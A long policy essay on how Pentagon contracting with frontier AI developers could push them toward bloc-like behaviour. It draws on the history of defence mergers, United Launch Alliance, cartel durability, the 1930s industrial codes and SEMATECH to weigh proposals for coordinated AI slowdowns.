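If the developers had been a bloc on military terms, this dispute would have shown it, but none of Anthropic's main competitors turned down the work. They were willing to help in ways that required little sacrifice. Industry trade associations supported Anthropic in the appeals court through TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). TechNet's members include Google and Microsoft, which both signed classified agreements within days of the brief. As with lobbying and prices, the companies could act together except where breaking ranks would win them business.

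The government made the developers less likely to form a bloc. It did not divide an existing one, since they had never publicly agreed on common limits. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, told the appeals court that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to blacklisting, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic made a similar argument in its petition, according to Varona (2026), *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

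OpenAI's July principles are evidence that some limits survived, but the outcome of the dispute depends on which court's ruling stands. Under Lin's ruling, a developer that refuses a term loses the contract and keeps its other customers. Under the Washington ruling, it may also lose any customer's military work, whether or not officials can show bad faith. In the four-developer example, the first rule lets a company refuse a clause that costs it 5, but under the second, refusing could cost much more.

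By the summer, several developers had separately accepted the same formula for how the military may use their models. The result resembles a bloc that the government organised, though the companies still compete for the military's business on quality and speed.

### The case for and against several suppliers

Buying from several developers limits dependence on any one of them. Michael argued that the leading model changes every month or so, and that a military tied to one supplier could end up using an inferior model in wartime. The department can also test suppliers' models against each other, and a start-up such as Reflection gains a customer that might otherwise have bought only from the largest companies. If a safety failure forces one model out of service, soldiers can use another, whereas officials with a single supplier would be tempted to leave the faulty model running.

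Having several suppliers should also make an illegitimate seizure of power harder, since a usurper would need more than one of them. But that protection depends on each company's freedom to refuse. Suppose a president orders a surveillance programme that government lawyers consider lawful and that a court strikes down two years later. Four suppliers with their own usage policies could object at the outset, but under the standard clause all four have promised in advance not to. The clause doesn't require anyone to obey an illegal order, so it leaves the protection against an open coup mostly intact. It weakens the protection much more where the law is unclear, or where secrecy prevents a supplier from learning what its model is doing.

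Selling to the same customer could also change the developers. Companies whose models run throughout the armed forces will want good relations with the officials who renew their contracts, and those officials will be reluctant to see any of the companies fail. This hasn't gone far yet, given how little the announced contracts are worth. It would matter more if commercial growth stayed slow and military spending rose.

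A government could keep the benefits of having several suppliers without the common clause if it let each company's limits differ, accepted that some companies would refuse some work, and bought that work from others. Alternatively, Congress could write the limits itself, which OpenAI says it supports for the highest-risk military uses. Every supplier would then face the same rule, and officials could not waive it by changing a contract.

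### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy on AI. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not work as a research laboratory, so it doesn't pool the developers' research or train models. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role.

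The force's membership matters more to the developers than the report does. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, its leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Michael. A developer considering whether to refuse a Pentagon term now knows that Michael, the official it would be refusing, sits beside the head of an agency investigating it. Nothing public suggests that the two have used their positions to pressure developers. Still, the force brings the government's roles as customer and investigator closer together, which makes it easier to put pressure on every developer at once.

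The force will also review how companies report breaches, hacks and other incidents. A single reporting system would show officials every developer's failures, which no single developer can see, and could let them warn other developers early. That would be useful joint safety work and would not require the companies to talk to one another. The force is unlikely to coordinate a slowdown. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

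### A partnership that would absorb the companies

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a much closer union. The United States and its allies would set up a public-private partnership and move frontier training to facilities with extensive security controls. They would agree on and run a pilot project, increase their investment according to the results, and then add the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Belfield expects this to be safer and more legitimate than leaving frontier AI to either large technology companies or a single state.

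Companies would join to get access to advanced chips. Belfield points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, which is more concentrated than the supply of nuclear equipment. Governments could therefore refuse to let a developer accumulate chips unless it accepted their oversight. That would be a worse threat to a frontier developer than losing military contracts.

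One argument for governments to take over is cost. Belfield estimated that by 2030 a single training run might need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, and that building up to it would take hundreds of billions of dollars. But the largest American technology companies are already spending on that scale, so this argument is not compelling. The security argument does not depend on cost, but it does depend on further progress needing huge concentrations of chips. Belfield accepts that the case for the proposals would be much weaker if better methods or training spread across many sites removed that need.

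| | Parallel contracts | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Who trains frontier models | Competing companies | One joint project |
| Who sets the terms of use | One government, through a standard clause | The partner governments |
| Cost of refusing | Military work, and perhaps contractors' custom | Access to advanced chips |
| Who could block an abuse | A company that has kept its own limits | A partner government with a veto |

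The partnership would remove the companies as a check and might put allied governments in their place. Allied governments could be a better check than four suppliers that have all promised to accept any lawful use, because an ally does not depend on the Pentagon for a contract. Allies such as the Netherlands and Japan could also withhold the essential chip-making machines they produce. But the United States would lead the project, and an ally without a formal veto might find it as hard to refuse as Anthropic did.

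Parallel contracts could make such a partnership easier to create, since developers that work for the same department already have cleared staff, secure networks and common terms. The Trump administration has shown no interest in going further. Hegseth's strategy puts competition above centralised planning, and the department responded to the trouble with Anthropic by signing up more suppliers.

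## What happened to US defence contractors after the Cold War

In the 1990s the same department did the reverse, telling its suppliers that it could not support them all and helping to pay for their mergers. Most of this history concerns mergers, so it can show how a dominant buyer's terms change when it has fewer suppliers, but not whether companies that stay separate will start to act together. Two smaller parts of the history are more relevant to that question. In one, two rivals formed a joint venture that pooled only their rocket launches. In the other, rivals agreed to bid for weapons as a team.

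### The 1993 dinner

American defence spending began to decline after 1985 and fell by 17 per cent under President George H. W. Bush as the Cold War ended. President Clinton's budget for 1994 cut it by almost 8 per cent more after inflation. In 1993 his defence secretary, Les Aspin, and Aspin's deputy, William Perry, invited 20 to 25 industry leaders to dinner. According to *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025), Perry showed them a graph showing more companies than the smaller budget could support. He predicted that some would go out of business and urged the others to combine, though he said the Defense Department would not direct the mergers. Norman Augustine, who then ran the contractor Martin Marietta, named the dinner the Last Supper.

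Perry also said the department would reimburse some restructuring costs. Contractors on cost-based contracts charge the government for a share of their overheads, and the department agreed to count the cost of closing plants and dismissing staff after a merger as overhead. Critics called this "payoffs for layoffs". If restructuring costs $100 million and cost-based contracts bear 80 per cent of the new company's overheads, the government pays $80 million and gains only if it later saves more than that on weapons. In 1996 Congress tightened the terms, in most cases requiring expected savings of at least twice the cost.

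Mullins, a former Pentagon adviser, thinks the dinner gets too much of the blame. A senior official had already told defence executives in 1992 that mergers were inevitable. She cites an estimate that the number of companies supplying key defence sectors fell from 118,489 to 38,007 between 1982 and 1987, when the defence budget was mostly growing. By 1989 four companies had 97 per cent of the fighter aircraft business. She also cites research that found defence mergers followed the economy-wide merger wave more closely than they followed defence spending.

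Still, the timing suggests that the dinner had some effect. Carril and Duggan (2020) report in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* that the share of contract money going to the five largest contractors stayed roughly constant for nine years, then began to rise quickly in 1994. Mullins accepts that the department's encouragement may have sped up the mergers and helped some of them escape antitrust challenges they deserved. That is probably the fairest account of the government's role. The companies already had reasons to merge, and the department, their main customer, had told them in advance that it approved. Antitrust officials would ask for the department's opinion when they reviewed the mergers.

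### From Grumman to the blocked Lockheed deal

Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, and Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995. In 1997 Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, the largest contractor in 1990, and Raytheon bought the defence businesses of Hughes Aircraft and Texas Instruments. Between 1990 and 2000 the five largest contractors' share of contract spending rose from 21.7 to 31.3 per cent.

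In the fifth deal, Lockheed Martin agreed to buy Northrop Grumman in July 1997, but the Justice Department sued to stop it in March 1998 with the Pentagon's support, and the companies gave up that July. The government buys particular systems, and for some of those the two companies were among very few possible suppliers, even though together they had less than 14 per cent of all defence contract spending in 2000. A Justice Department official later said the main reason for the challenge was the merger's effect on innovation, more than its effect on prices.

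The government has since become warier of such deals. Lockheed Martin dropped its bid to buy the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne in February 2022, after the Federal Trade Commission sued, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake*.

### What "51 to 5" counts

The most commonly quoted figures come from the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), which reports that the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors fell from 51 to 5. The five are Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing.

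The department took the figure from a 2002 commission on the aerospace industry, so the fall was complete twenty years before the report. Companies outside the five also hold prime contracts. The same report names Huntington Ingalls as one of two builders of surface warships, and Oshkosh and AM General as makers of military vehicles. In Carril and Duggan's data, the top five received 30.2 per cent of contract dollars in 2016.

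The department's counts for particular weapons also need checking, but they are more informative because a navy that needs a destroyer cannot buy another kind of equipment instead.

| Type of system | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 | What the 2020 count includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 | Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Raytheon |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 | Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman |
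| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 | Boeing and Hughes separately, although Boeing bought Hughes's satellite business in 2000 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 | Boeing and Lockheed Martin separately, although they had sold launches to the government jointly since 2006; no SpaceX |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 | General Dynamics, Huntington Ingalls |

The number of missile and aircraft suppliers had finished falling by 1998. The count of two rocket suppliers in 2020 is correct, but for the wrong reason, since the actual suppliers were the joint venture and SpaceX.

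How much competition remains depends on the measure. The Department of Defense calls a contract competitive if at least two companies offered to do the work. More than 90 per cent of contract actions are competitive, since most are for things like food service and building maintenance. Competitive contracts account for between 50 and 60 per cent of the money spent, and between 15 and 40 per cent of the money spent on major weapons and equipment.

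### What the mergers did to contracts and costs

To separate the effect of the mergers from everything else that was changing in the 1990s, Carril and Duggan sorted records of 4.3 million contract actions from 1985 to 2001 into 97 markets, such as guided missiles or medical services. A merger raises concentration only in markets where both companies already sell, and it should raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by twice the product of their market shares. Before they merged, Lockheed had 21.6 per cent of guided-missile contracts and Martin Marietta had 4.9 per cent, so the deal should have raised the index there by about 210 points. In weapons such as guns, Martin Marietta had 20.7 per cent and Lockheed almost nothing, so the deal should have raised it by about one point. Carril and Duggan then checked whether contracts changed more in the markets where the mergers should have raised concentration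 more.

Mergers left the government with worse contract terms. A merger of two companies with 10 per cent of a market each, which adds 200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, raised the share of spending awarded without competition, or after only one bid, by about 7 percentage points from an average of 42 per cent. It also moved about 5 percentage points of spending from fixed-price to cost-plus contracts, under which the government pays the contractor's costs plus a fee and so bears the risk of overruns. Cost-plus contracts had made up only 15 per cent of spending, so this was a large change, although the evidence for it is statistically weaker than the evidence on bidding.

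The blocked merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman provided a check on whether mergers caused the changes in competition. If companies merged wherever they expected competition to fade anyway, the markets where those two overlapped should have changed in the same way as markets where mergers went through, but they did not.

Carril and Duggan found no sign that the mergers raised costs. Spending fell in the markets that became more concentrated, and officials there had to amend fewer contracts afterwards. Among 194 major weapons programmes, those run by merged contractors cost 1 to 2 per cent more than the others, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Carril and Duggan think the most likely explanation is the government's power as a buyer. Lockheed Martin gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from the US government, so if it overcharged on one programme it could lose the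 next.

The study's data do not show how many units each contract bought, so spending might have fallen because the department ordered less. The data also do not measure quality, and a contractor with little competition might skimp on testing without changing its price. The study raises the possibility that a few giant companies find it easier to capture the officials who buy from them, but it could not test this.

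### Sole-source prices, lobbying and officials who change sides

Auditors have found overcharging for spare parts, which get less attention than the major programmes. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general examined 47 parts from TransDigm, a company that buys up makers of aircraft components, many of which have no competitor. He treated a profit of 15 per cent as reasonable and found that TransDigm had earned more than that on 46 of the parts, for a total of $16.1 million in excess profit. Most of the orders were too small for the law to require the company to disclose its costs. TransDigm disputed the method but returned the money. A second audit in 2021 found at least $20.8 million more in excess profit.

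These audits are more consistent with Carril and Duggan's results than they first appear. A government can restrain a contractor when both sides expect another huge programme and Congress reads the cost reports. It has much less control over the price of a valve that only one company makes and that a junior official must order before an aircraft can fly. The sums were small for the Pentagon. The auditors also chose a supplier already under suspicion, so the figure of 46 out of 47 may not be typical.

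Contractors also have political influence, but it began before the mergers. Dick Cheney, as defense secretary from 1989 to 1993, tried to cancel whole programmes and Congress stopped him. The Clinton administration handed three maintenance depots to private companies partly to keep jobs in the surrounding towns. Lockheed Martin spent about $14 million on federal lobbying in 2023, less than Meta now spends in a year, but Lockheed also has factories and suppliers in most states. AI developers employ far fewer people, so fewer members of Congress have a local reason to defend them.

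The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that 14 large contractors employed 1,718 recent senior and procurement officials from the Defense Department in 2019. That number indicates how much opportunity there is for favours, but not how many officials gave them. In an earlier case, Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force buyer, arranged a job at Boeing while negotiating a deal with the company for tanker aircraft. She admitted favouring Boeing and went to prison in 2005.

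According to Mullins, the Defense Department cut its procurement workforce by half between 1989 and 1999, leaving fewer people to manage contracts with larger companies.

### United Launch Alliance

By 2005 Boeing and Lockheed Martin were the only two companies that could launch the government's heavier satellites, and they were bitter enemies. In 2003 the Air Force had taken seven launches away from Boeing after finding that it held thousands of pages of Lockheed's confidential documents, and Lockheed had sued Boeing. In May 2005 they announced that they would put their rocket businesses, Boeing's Delta and Lockheed's Atlas, into a company they would own equally, United Launch Alliance (ULA). The agreement also ended the lawsuit. Open hostility between AI developers is therefore less likely to prevent a joint venture than it might seem.

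The parent companies did not merge, and they went on competing to build satellites and aircraft. But neither could gain by underbidding the other for a launch, because each would own half of the winner. On government launches they were a complete bloc. The FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2006) states that combining the only two competitors "will result in a monopoly".

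Boeing and Lockheed already competed little on price. A presidential directive required the country to keep two independent ways of reaching orbit, so the Defense Department paid both companies' fixed costs and then only the added cost of each launch. The two companies still competed on reliability, because the department could award launches more than two years away to either. The FTC expected price competition to return after the arrangement expired in 2011.

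The Pentagon wanted the deal anyway, arguing that one team launching more often would make fewer mistakes and that each rocket would benefit from the other company's technology. The FTC accepted this 5–0 in October 2006, though one commissioner wrote that she did so reluctantly. FlightGlobal's *DoD gives go-ahead to Boeing/Lockheed joint venture* reported that competitors feared the venture could still distort the launch market.

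The FTC left the monopoly in place but tried to stop it from spreading to satellites, because the government would regulate ULA's launch prices but not what its parent companies, Boeing and Lockheed, charged for satellites. ULA had to give every satellite maker the same help, including Northrop Grumman, which competed with its parents. When Boeing or Lockheed sold a satellite and its launch as a package, they had to consider other launch companies on equal terms and could not choose ULA without permission. Staff who had seen a rival's secrets at ULA could not work on a competing project for a year. A compliance officer appointed by the defense secretary could inspect the companies' premises and demand documents.

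### How SpaceX broke the monopoly

The FTC thought a new competitor was unlikely to undo the harm. SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002, had not yet launched a rocket successfully, and the government bought heavy launches only from companies with a record of success. SpaceX had sued to stop the venture, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2006, largely because the company had no rocket ready to compete.

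William Kovacic, one of the commissioners, writes in *Competition Policy Retrospective* that the Defense Department and NASA also gave the commissioners a spoken assurance, left out of the settlement, that they would do their best to help new launch companies, especially SpaceX. NASA kept the promise first, by paying SpaceX to develop a rocket and then buying flights. The Air Force took longer. SpaceX sued it in 2014 for ordering dozens of rocket cores from ULA without competition, and the Air Force approved SpaceX's rocket for its satellites only in 2015.

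In April 2016 SpaceX won its first competed contract for a military satellite launch, more than nine years after ULA began work. ULA did not bid. The Air Force said the price, $82.7 million, was about 40 per cent below its estimate of what it would have paid before. By 2025 SpaceX was getting 28 out of 54 of the military's most demanding launches, with 19 going to ULA and 7 to Blue Origin.

A rival believed ULA had tried to protect its position in the meantime. PYMNTS relayed a Reuters report that the FTC was examining ULA's exclusive deal for a Russian-designed engine. The deal allegedly kept the engine from Orbital Sciences, another rocket company.

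Kovacic tentatively concludes that approving ULA was a sound decision, because the venture made 140 launches without a failure up to July 2020 and new suppliers entered the market. He acknowledges that he voted for it and is not a neutral observer. The launch record is impressive, but nobody can know how often two separate companies would have failed. SpaceX's entry is also a poor argument for the venture, since it took two lawsuits, a government customer that wanted a rival to exist, and a founder willing to spend $100 million of his own money. Even then, the monopoly lasted about a decade.

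### Bidding as a team

Rivals can also work together on a single contract. Under a teaming agreement, companies either form a partnership to bid or agree that one will bid and hire the others as subcontractors. Federal procurement rules recognise these agreements but give them no protection from antitrust law.

Some teams of contractors combine abilities that no member has alone. Satellite makers and launch companies often bid together, for example, because a satellite has to fit its rocket. Other teams bring together companies that could have competed. In 1986 Lockheed, Boeing and General Dynamics each bid to design a new fighter for the Air Force, but agreed that if one was chosen, the other two would join it. Lockheed was chosen, and their joint design became the F-22. The companies competed in the early stage, when ideas mattered most, and shared the work afterwards.

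The two American shipyards that can build nuclear submarines have built the Virginia class together since 1997, each making particular sections of every boat. Congress approved this because the Navy was ordering too few submarines to keep two competing yards in business. The Justice Department objected to a similar arrangement in a less specialised field. In 1994 it sued Alliant Techsystems and Aerojet, the only two suppliers of a type of cluster bomb, over a joint bid they had submitted in 1992 after previously competing for the Army's orders. The companies settled the case.

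These cases differ in whether the members could have done the work separately and whether the government had agreed to give up competition between them. Palantir and Anthropic could defend a team in which Palantir supplied the Maven software and Anthropic supplied the model. OpenAI and Google could each supply a model alone, so a joint bid from them would look more like the cluster bomb case.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

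| | Defence contractors | Frontier developers at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant buyer | The government is the main or only customer for most weapons | The government dominates only classified work |
| Private revenue | About 30 per cent at Lockheed Martin, including sales to foreign governments | Nearly all |
| Speed of entry | SpaceX needed 14 years to win a competed military launch | xAI had a top-three model within 17 months |
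| Contracts | Often cost-plus, especially after mergers | Mostly fixed prices |
| Replacing a supplier | Can take a decade | The Pentagon moved about 90 per cent of classified work off Claude in seven months |

The first row weakens the most reassuring finding in the defence record, that costs stayed down after the mergers. If they stayed down because one powerful customer could punish overcharging, the businesses and subscribers who buy most AI would lack the same protection, since none of them is large enough to discipline four developers acting together. The government might get a fair price from such a bloc while everyone else paid more.

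The same row also shows why the Pentagon could not repeat the 1993 dinner with AI companies today. Perry's warning worked because his guests depended on the Pentagon's budget. Military contracts make up so little of the frontier developers' revenue that losing them would not force any of them to merge.

AI developers could come to depend on military contracts, as American shipyards did. In 1981 the Reagan administration ended the subsidy that had let the yards compete with foreign ones. Commercial orders collapsed while the Navy expanded, and by 1985 the military accounted for 93 per cent of the work. The yards became dependent on the government mainly because they lost their other customers. AI developers have promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that private sales will keep growing. If sales stop growing, military contracts will matter much more to the remaining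 companies, and officials will influence which of them survive.

Entry is much faster in AI. xAI built a good public model in 17 months, although classified work also requires security clearance. The Pentagon's agreement with the start-up Reflection resembles NASA's early support for SpaceX, at least in that it gives a new company a government customer before it has a long record.

Of the defence industry's features, cost-based contracts would change AI the most if they spread to it. When the government paid the fixed costs of both launch companies, they had little reason to undercut each other, and price competition disappeared without any agreement between them. AI developers bear their own losses, so each still needs to win customers. If a government paid for their training runs, as it might in a public-private partnership, they would be under much less pressure to compete, even if they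 remained separate companies.

Dependence is hard to reverse once a buyer has lost its alternatives. In 1982 the Army hired Northrop to run support services at Fort Eustis in Virginia because its bid was $13.9 million below the estimate for government staff. The work ended up costing $600,000 more than government staff would have, and by then the Army no longer had the people to take it back. War on the Rocks describes a government in this position as "perpetually captive" to a lone prime contractor. The Pentagon avoided this dependence with Claude because rival models were available.

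SpaceX is worth watching because it now sells the government both rockets and AI. In June 2025, during a public quarrel, President Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts, and Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carried American astronauts to the space station. NASA had no other American spacecraft ready to replace it. Musk withdrew his threat within hours, and the government kept buying from SpaceX.

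## How long cartels last, and what government backing changes

United Launch Alliance kept its monopoly for about a decade, with the government's approval and money. Private cartels, which usually have neither, last about five years on average, according to *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a review of decades of research. Many collapse within a year, others last between five and ten years, and the De Beers diamond cartel went about a century before its first breakdown. Ordinary businesses do not last much longer. Of the companies that entered American industries between 1963 and 1982, about 62 per cent left within five years.

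### Why cartels end

Studies of individual cartels suggest that secret price-cutting is not the main threat to them, contrary to Stigler's view. In the 19 industries that Levenstein and Suslow examined most closely, cheating ended fewer than a tenth of the cartels, while new competitors ended just over a third and disputes over how to share the market ended about a quarter. In larger samples, internal conflict accounts for between 24 and 59 per cent of failures, but that category includes open quarrels as well as secret cheating.

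The vitamin B6 cartel of the early 1990s shows how fast outsiders can break an agreement. Chinese producers' share of the world market rose from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993, and the members abandoned the agreement the next year. The case comes from Levenstein and Suslow's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), a study of 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had punished since 1990. These cartels lasted 8.1 years on average.

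Cartels with a plan for compensating members whose sales fell short were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up. Retaliation may be a symptom of a failing cartel as well as a cause, but the result fits the older case studies, in which members of successful cartels spent heavily on watching one another to avoid needing price wars. European cardboard makers, for example, sent regular reports on orders and production to a Swiss firm, which returned combined figures. Members close to bankruptcy were a particular danger to a cartel because they needed money too urgently to wait for the gains from keeping to the agreement.

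Antitrust action ended almost 80 per cent of the 81 cartels, partly because Levenstein and Suslow chose only cartels that had ended in a conviction. Some members also helped the authorities because they no longer found collusion worthwhile. The French chemical company Rhône-Poulenc reported a cartel in methionine, an animal-feed additive, after Monsanto had refused to join and kept prices down. It did not report its cartel in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the whole world market. The methylglucamine cartel would probably have lasted longer without antitrust law, but the methionine cartel was already failing.

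### Cartels that nobody discovered

Most of these figures describe discovered cartels, and undiscovered ones may be different. In *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?*, Harrington and Wei (2017) showed that data on discovered cartels can overstate how long cartels typically last, because unstable cartels often collapse before anyone notices them, or understate it, because cartels that are easy to detect get caught early. In most of their simulations, the error was less than 20 per cent.

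A cartel has an estimated 17 per cent chance each year of collapsing or being discovered. At that rate, about 39 per cent of cartels would survive five years and 16 per cent would survive ten. The estimate combines collapse and discovery, so we cannot tell from it how many cartels escape detection.

Finnish records offer a way around the problem, because cartels were legal in Finland until the early 1990s and could register with the government. *Cartels Uncovered* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) found a known nationwide cartel at some point between 1951 and 1990 in 134 of 193 manufacturing industries. It estimated that nearly all of Finnish manufacturing was cartelised by the end of the 1980s, because industries kept forming cartels and few cartels broke up. The estimate relies on a statistical model to fill in years and industries with no records, but the count of 134 comes from the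 register alone.

### What a government can add

The Finnish state did little to enforce these agreements. The cartels mostly policed themselves and seldom went to court. About 30 per cent had rules for monitoring members and 18 per cent had fines. Legal permission seems to have been enough for cartels to spread.

Legal permission does not always make a cartel last longer. The Webb–Pomerene Act of 1918 exempted American export cartels from antitrust law, but the typical one stayed active for about 5.3 years, no longer than the illegal cartels that American prosecutors caught. The exemption did not bind foreign competitors. Japanese export cartels, which had their government's active support, lasted about ten years on average.

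A government can strengthen a cartel in three ways. It can make the agreement enforceable in court. It can punish cheats itself, which spares the other members the cost of a price war. It can also keep newcomers out through licences, tariffs or rules that only existing companies can meet. American salt producers in the nineteenth century had help from some state regulators, but new producers kept entering and each arrangement collapsed within a year or two. American railways' voluntary pools generally broke down within two to five years, and some historians think the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator created in 1887, helped the railways achieve the lasting coordination they could not achieve by themselves.

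### The industrial codes of 1933 to 1935

Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act in June 1933, when about a quarter of American workers were unemployed and many officials blamed the Depression partly on ruinous competition. The Act let each industry write a "code of fair competition" and exempted companies that followed it from antitrust law. In return, the codes had to set minimum wages and maximum hours and recognise workers' right to bargain collectively.

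An industry's trade association usually drafted the code. A new agency, the National Recovery Administration, held hearings and negotiated changes, and the president approved the result. Industries wrote roughly 700 codes in two years, far more than officials could examine closely. Each industry then had a "code authority", made up mostly of people from that industry, to collect reports and handle complaints. A review board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow reported in 1934 that many codes favoured large companies over small ones.

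Many codes set minimum prices or banned sales below cost. Others made companies file their prices with the code authority and wait several days before a cut took effect, so rivals could match it before the company won any customers. The cotton textile code limited mills to two 40-hour shifts a week, which restricted output directly.

Companies that complied could display a Blue Eagle emblem, and the government urged people to shop only where they saw it. This worked for some months, but businesses began to ignore the codes when they saw rivals do so without punishment. The law set fines of up to $500 for each day of violation. A small sawmill that earned an extra $50 a day by undercutting the code price would gain by cheating unless its chance of conviction was above one in ten, and with thousands of sawmills to watch, the chance was probably much lower. Officials also avoided some court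 cases because they feared that judges would strike down the Act. They gave up on minimum prices for lumber in December 1934.

The codes suited some industries better than others. According to research that Levenstein and Suslow cite, macaroni makers could not collude even with legal permission, because large, efficient producers wanted a much lower price than small ones did. Steel had a few large companies with long experience of cooperation. The economist Jonathan Baker found that the code made cooperation the best choice for each of them, and that when demand fell unexpectedly, they did not assume somebody was cheating.

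### The dispute over prices and output

Wholesale prices rose by about 14 per cent between 1933 and 1934, but dollar devaluation and the government's farm programmes also pushed them up. Industrial production rose by more than half between March and July 1933, before most codes existed, and then fell by about a fifth by November. Some of that fall was probably because companies had hurried to produce goods in the summer before wages went up.

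Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian argued in 2004 that the codes, together with later policies that kept wages and prices high, accounted for about 60 per cent of the gap between American output and its long-run trend from 1934 to 1939. Gauti Eggertsson replied in 2012 that the codes had helped the recovery. Interest rates were already near zero, he argued, so expecting prices to rise made borrowing cheaper in real terms and led people to spend more.

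Both arguments rest on models of the whole economy, and it is hard to tell from one unusual decade which model is right. The disagreement matters less for AI than it may seem, because Eggertsson's argument applies to an economy with falling prices and interest rates near zero. It gives no reason to think that customers of a particular industry gain when its firms restrict output.

### The Schechter decision

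The Schechter brothers ran poultry slaughterhouses in Brooklyn. Prosecutors charged them with breaking the live poultry code by selling an unfit chicken, letting customers choose individual birds, and violating the rules on wages and hours. On 27 May 1935 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned their convictions and ended the codes. The justices held that the brothers' local business was beyond Congress's power over interstate commerce, and that Congress had given the president almost unlimited power to make law. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes also wrote that Congress could not let trade associations make binding laws for their own industries.

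Much the same objection could apply to the self-regulator that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning for AI if Congress made its rules compulsory without giving an agency the power to review and change them. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, is less open to the objection because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it.

Baker found that the steel companies kept cooperating through the later 1930s, after the code had ended, with only mild episodes of price competition. He concluded that the agency "taught the steel producers how to collude".

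### SEMATECH and the chip price floors

In the mid-1980s Japanese companies overtook American ones in world sales of computer chips. In response, the US government negotiated a 1986 agreement with Japan that set minimum prices for Japanese memory chips. It also paid for SEMATECH, a research consortium that 14 American chip companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded in 1987. A 1984 law had already reduced the antitrust risk of joint research by requiring courts to judge it under the rule of reason and by limiting damages against registered ventures.

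SEMATECH's members paid 1 per cent of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year, and the Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year. The members had planned to develop manufacturing methods together, but were reluctant to show rivals their best techniques. SEMATECH therefore concentrated on helping the companies that made chip-manufacturing equipment, which every member needed. It did not sell chips, and its members went on competing in price and design.

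American chipmakers regained the world lead by 1993, but it is unclear how much the SEMATECH consortium contributed, since Intel's processors were also selling very well. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that members cut their own research spending by about 9 per cent, which they thought was because members no longer duplicated one another's work. Lower spending could also mean that rivals are competing less hard, so a similar fall among AI developers would be ambiguous too. Some small chipmakers complained that the consortium served the largest companies, and three founding members had left by 1993. The remaining members gave up federal money in 1996.

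The minimum prices, by contrast, helped make memory chips scarce and expensive in 1987 and 1988, and Japanese producers earned large profits. Strong demand for computers was partly responsible, but the two governments had also given the producers a reason not to undercut one another.

| | Industrial codes | Chip agreement of 1986 | SEMATECH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters covered | Prices, output, wages and hours | Prices of memory chips | Manufacturing research |
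| Who set the terms | Trade associations, with government approval | Two governments | Members and a government funder |
| Effect on outsiders | Bound every company in the industry | High prices helped Korean producers grow | Free to compete, but small companies found the fees high |
| End | Supreme Court, 1935 | Renewed without price floors, 1991 | Federal money ended, 1996 |

### What backing would do for AI developers

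A voluntary agreement among the leading AI developers to slow down would face the problems that end most cartels. Open-weight developers are about four months behind and would gain customers, as the Chinese vitamin producers did. Members would also quarrel over terms, since a slowdown that preserves everyone's position suits the leader better than a company trying to catch up. Neither OpenAI, with its large losses, nor Anthropic, with its large payments to suppliers, could easily afford to wait. The cartels in these studies lasted five years or more on average, but they mostly sold established products such as chemicals, so a joint slowdown in AI would probably be shorter.

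Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when one model fails a safety test, every developer working on similar models should pause. Like a cartel's compensation plan, this deals with part of the problem, because a developer whose model fails would not fall behind the others. But each developer would also have a reason to hope that its rivals' tests were lenient, since a rival's failure would stop its own work.

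The antitrust exemption that developers have requested would remove the legal risk, but it would not stop a member from leaving or an outsider from catching up. It might therefore do little more for a slowdown than the Webb–Pomerene Act did for exporters. A law like the one Amodei proposed in November would be much stronger because it would bind outsiders too.

Such a law could enforce safety or protect the established companies, depending partly on what it restricts and who applies it. A rule that delays a model until it passes a test restricts dangerous products, whereas a limit on how many models each company may release a year restricts output, as the cotton code did, whether or not the models are dangerous. Code authorities let companies judge their competitors. Public inspectors have no sales to protect, although companies may still influence them.

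The treatment of newcomers is harder to judge. If any developer can pass the same test at a reasonable cost, the rule leaves the market open. If entry depends on the existing members' approval, or on a test that no open-weight model could pass, even a harmless one, members gain protection from their strongest competitors. A strict test might still be right for the most dangerous models.

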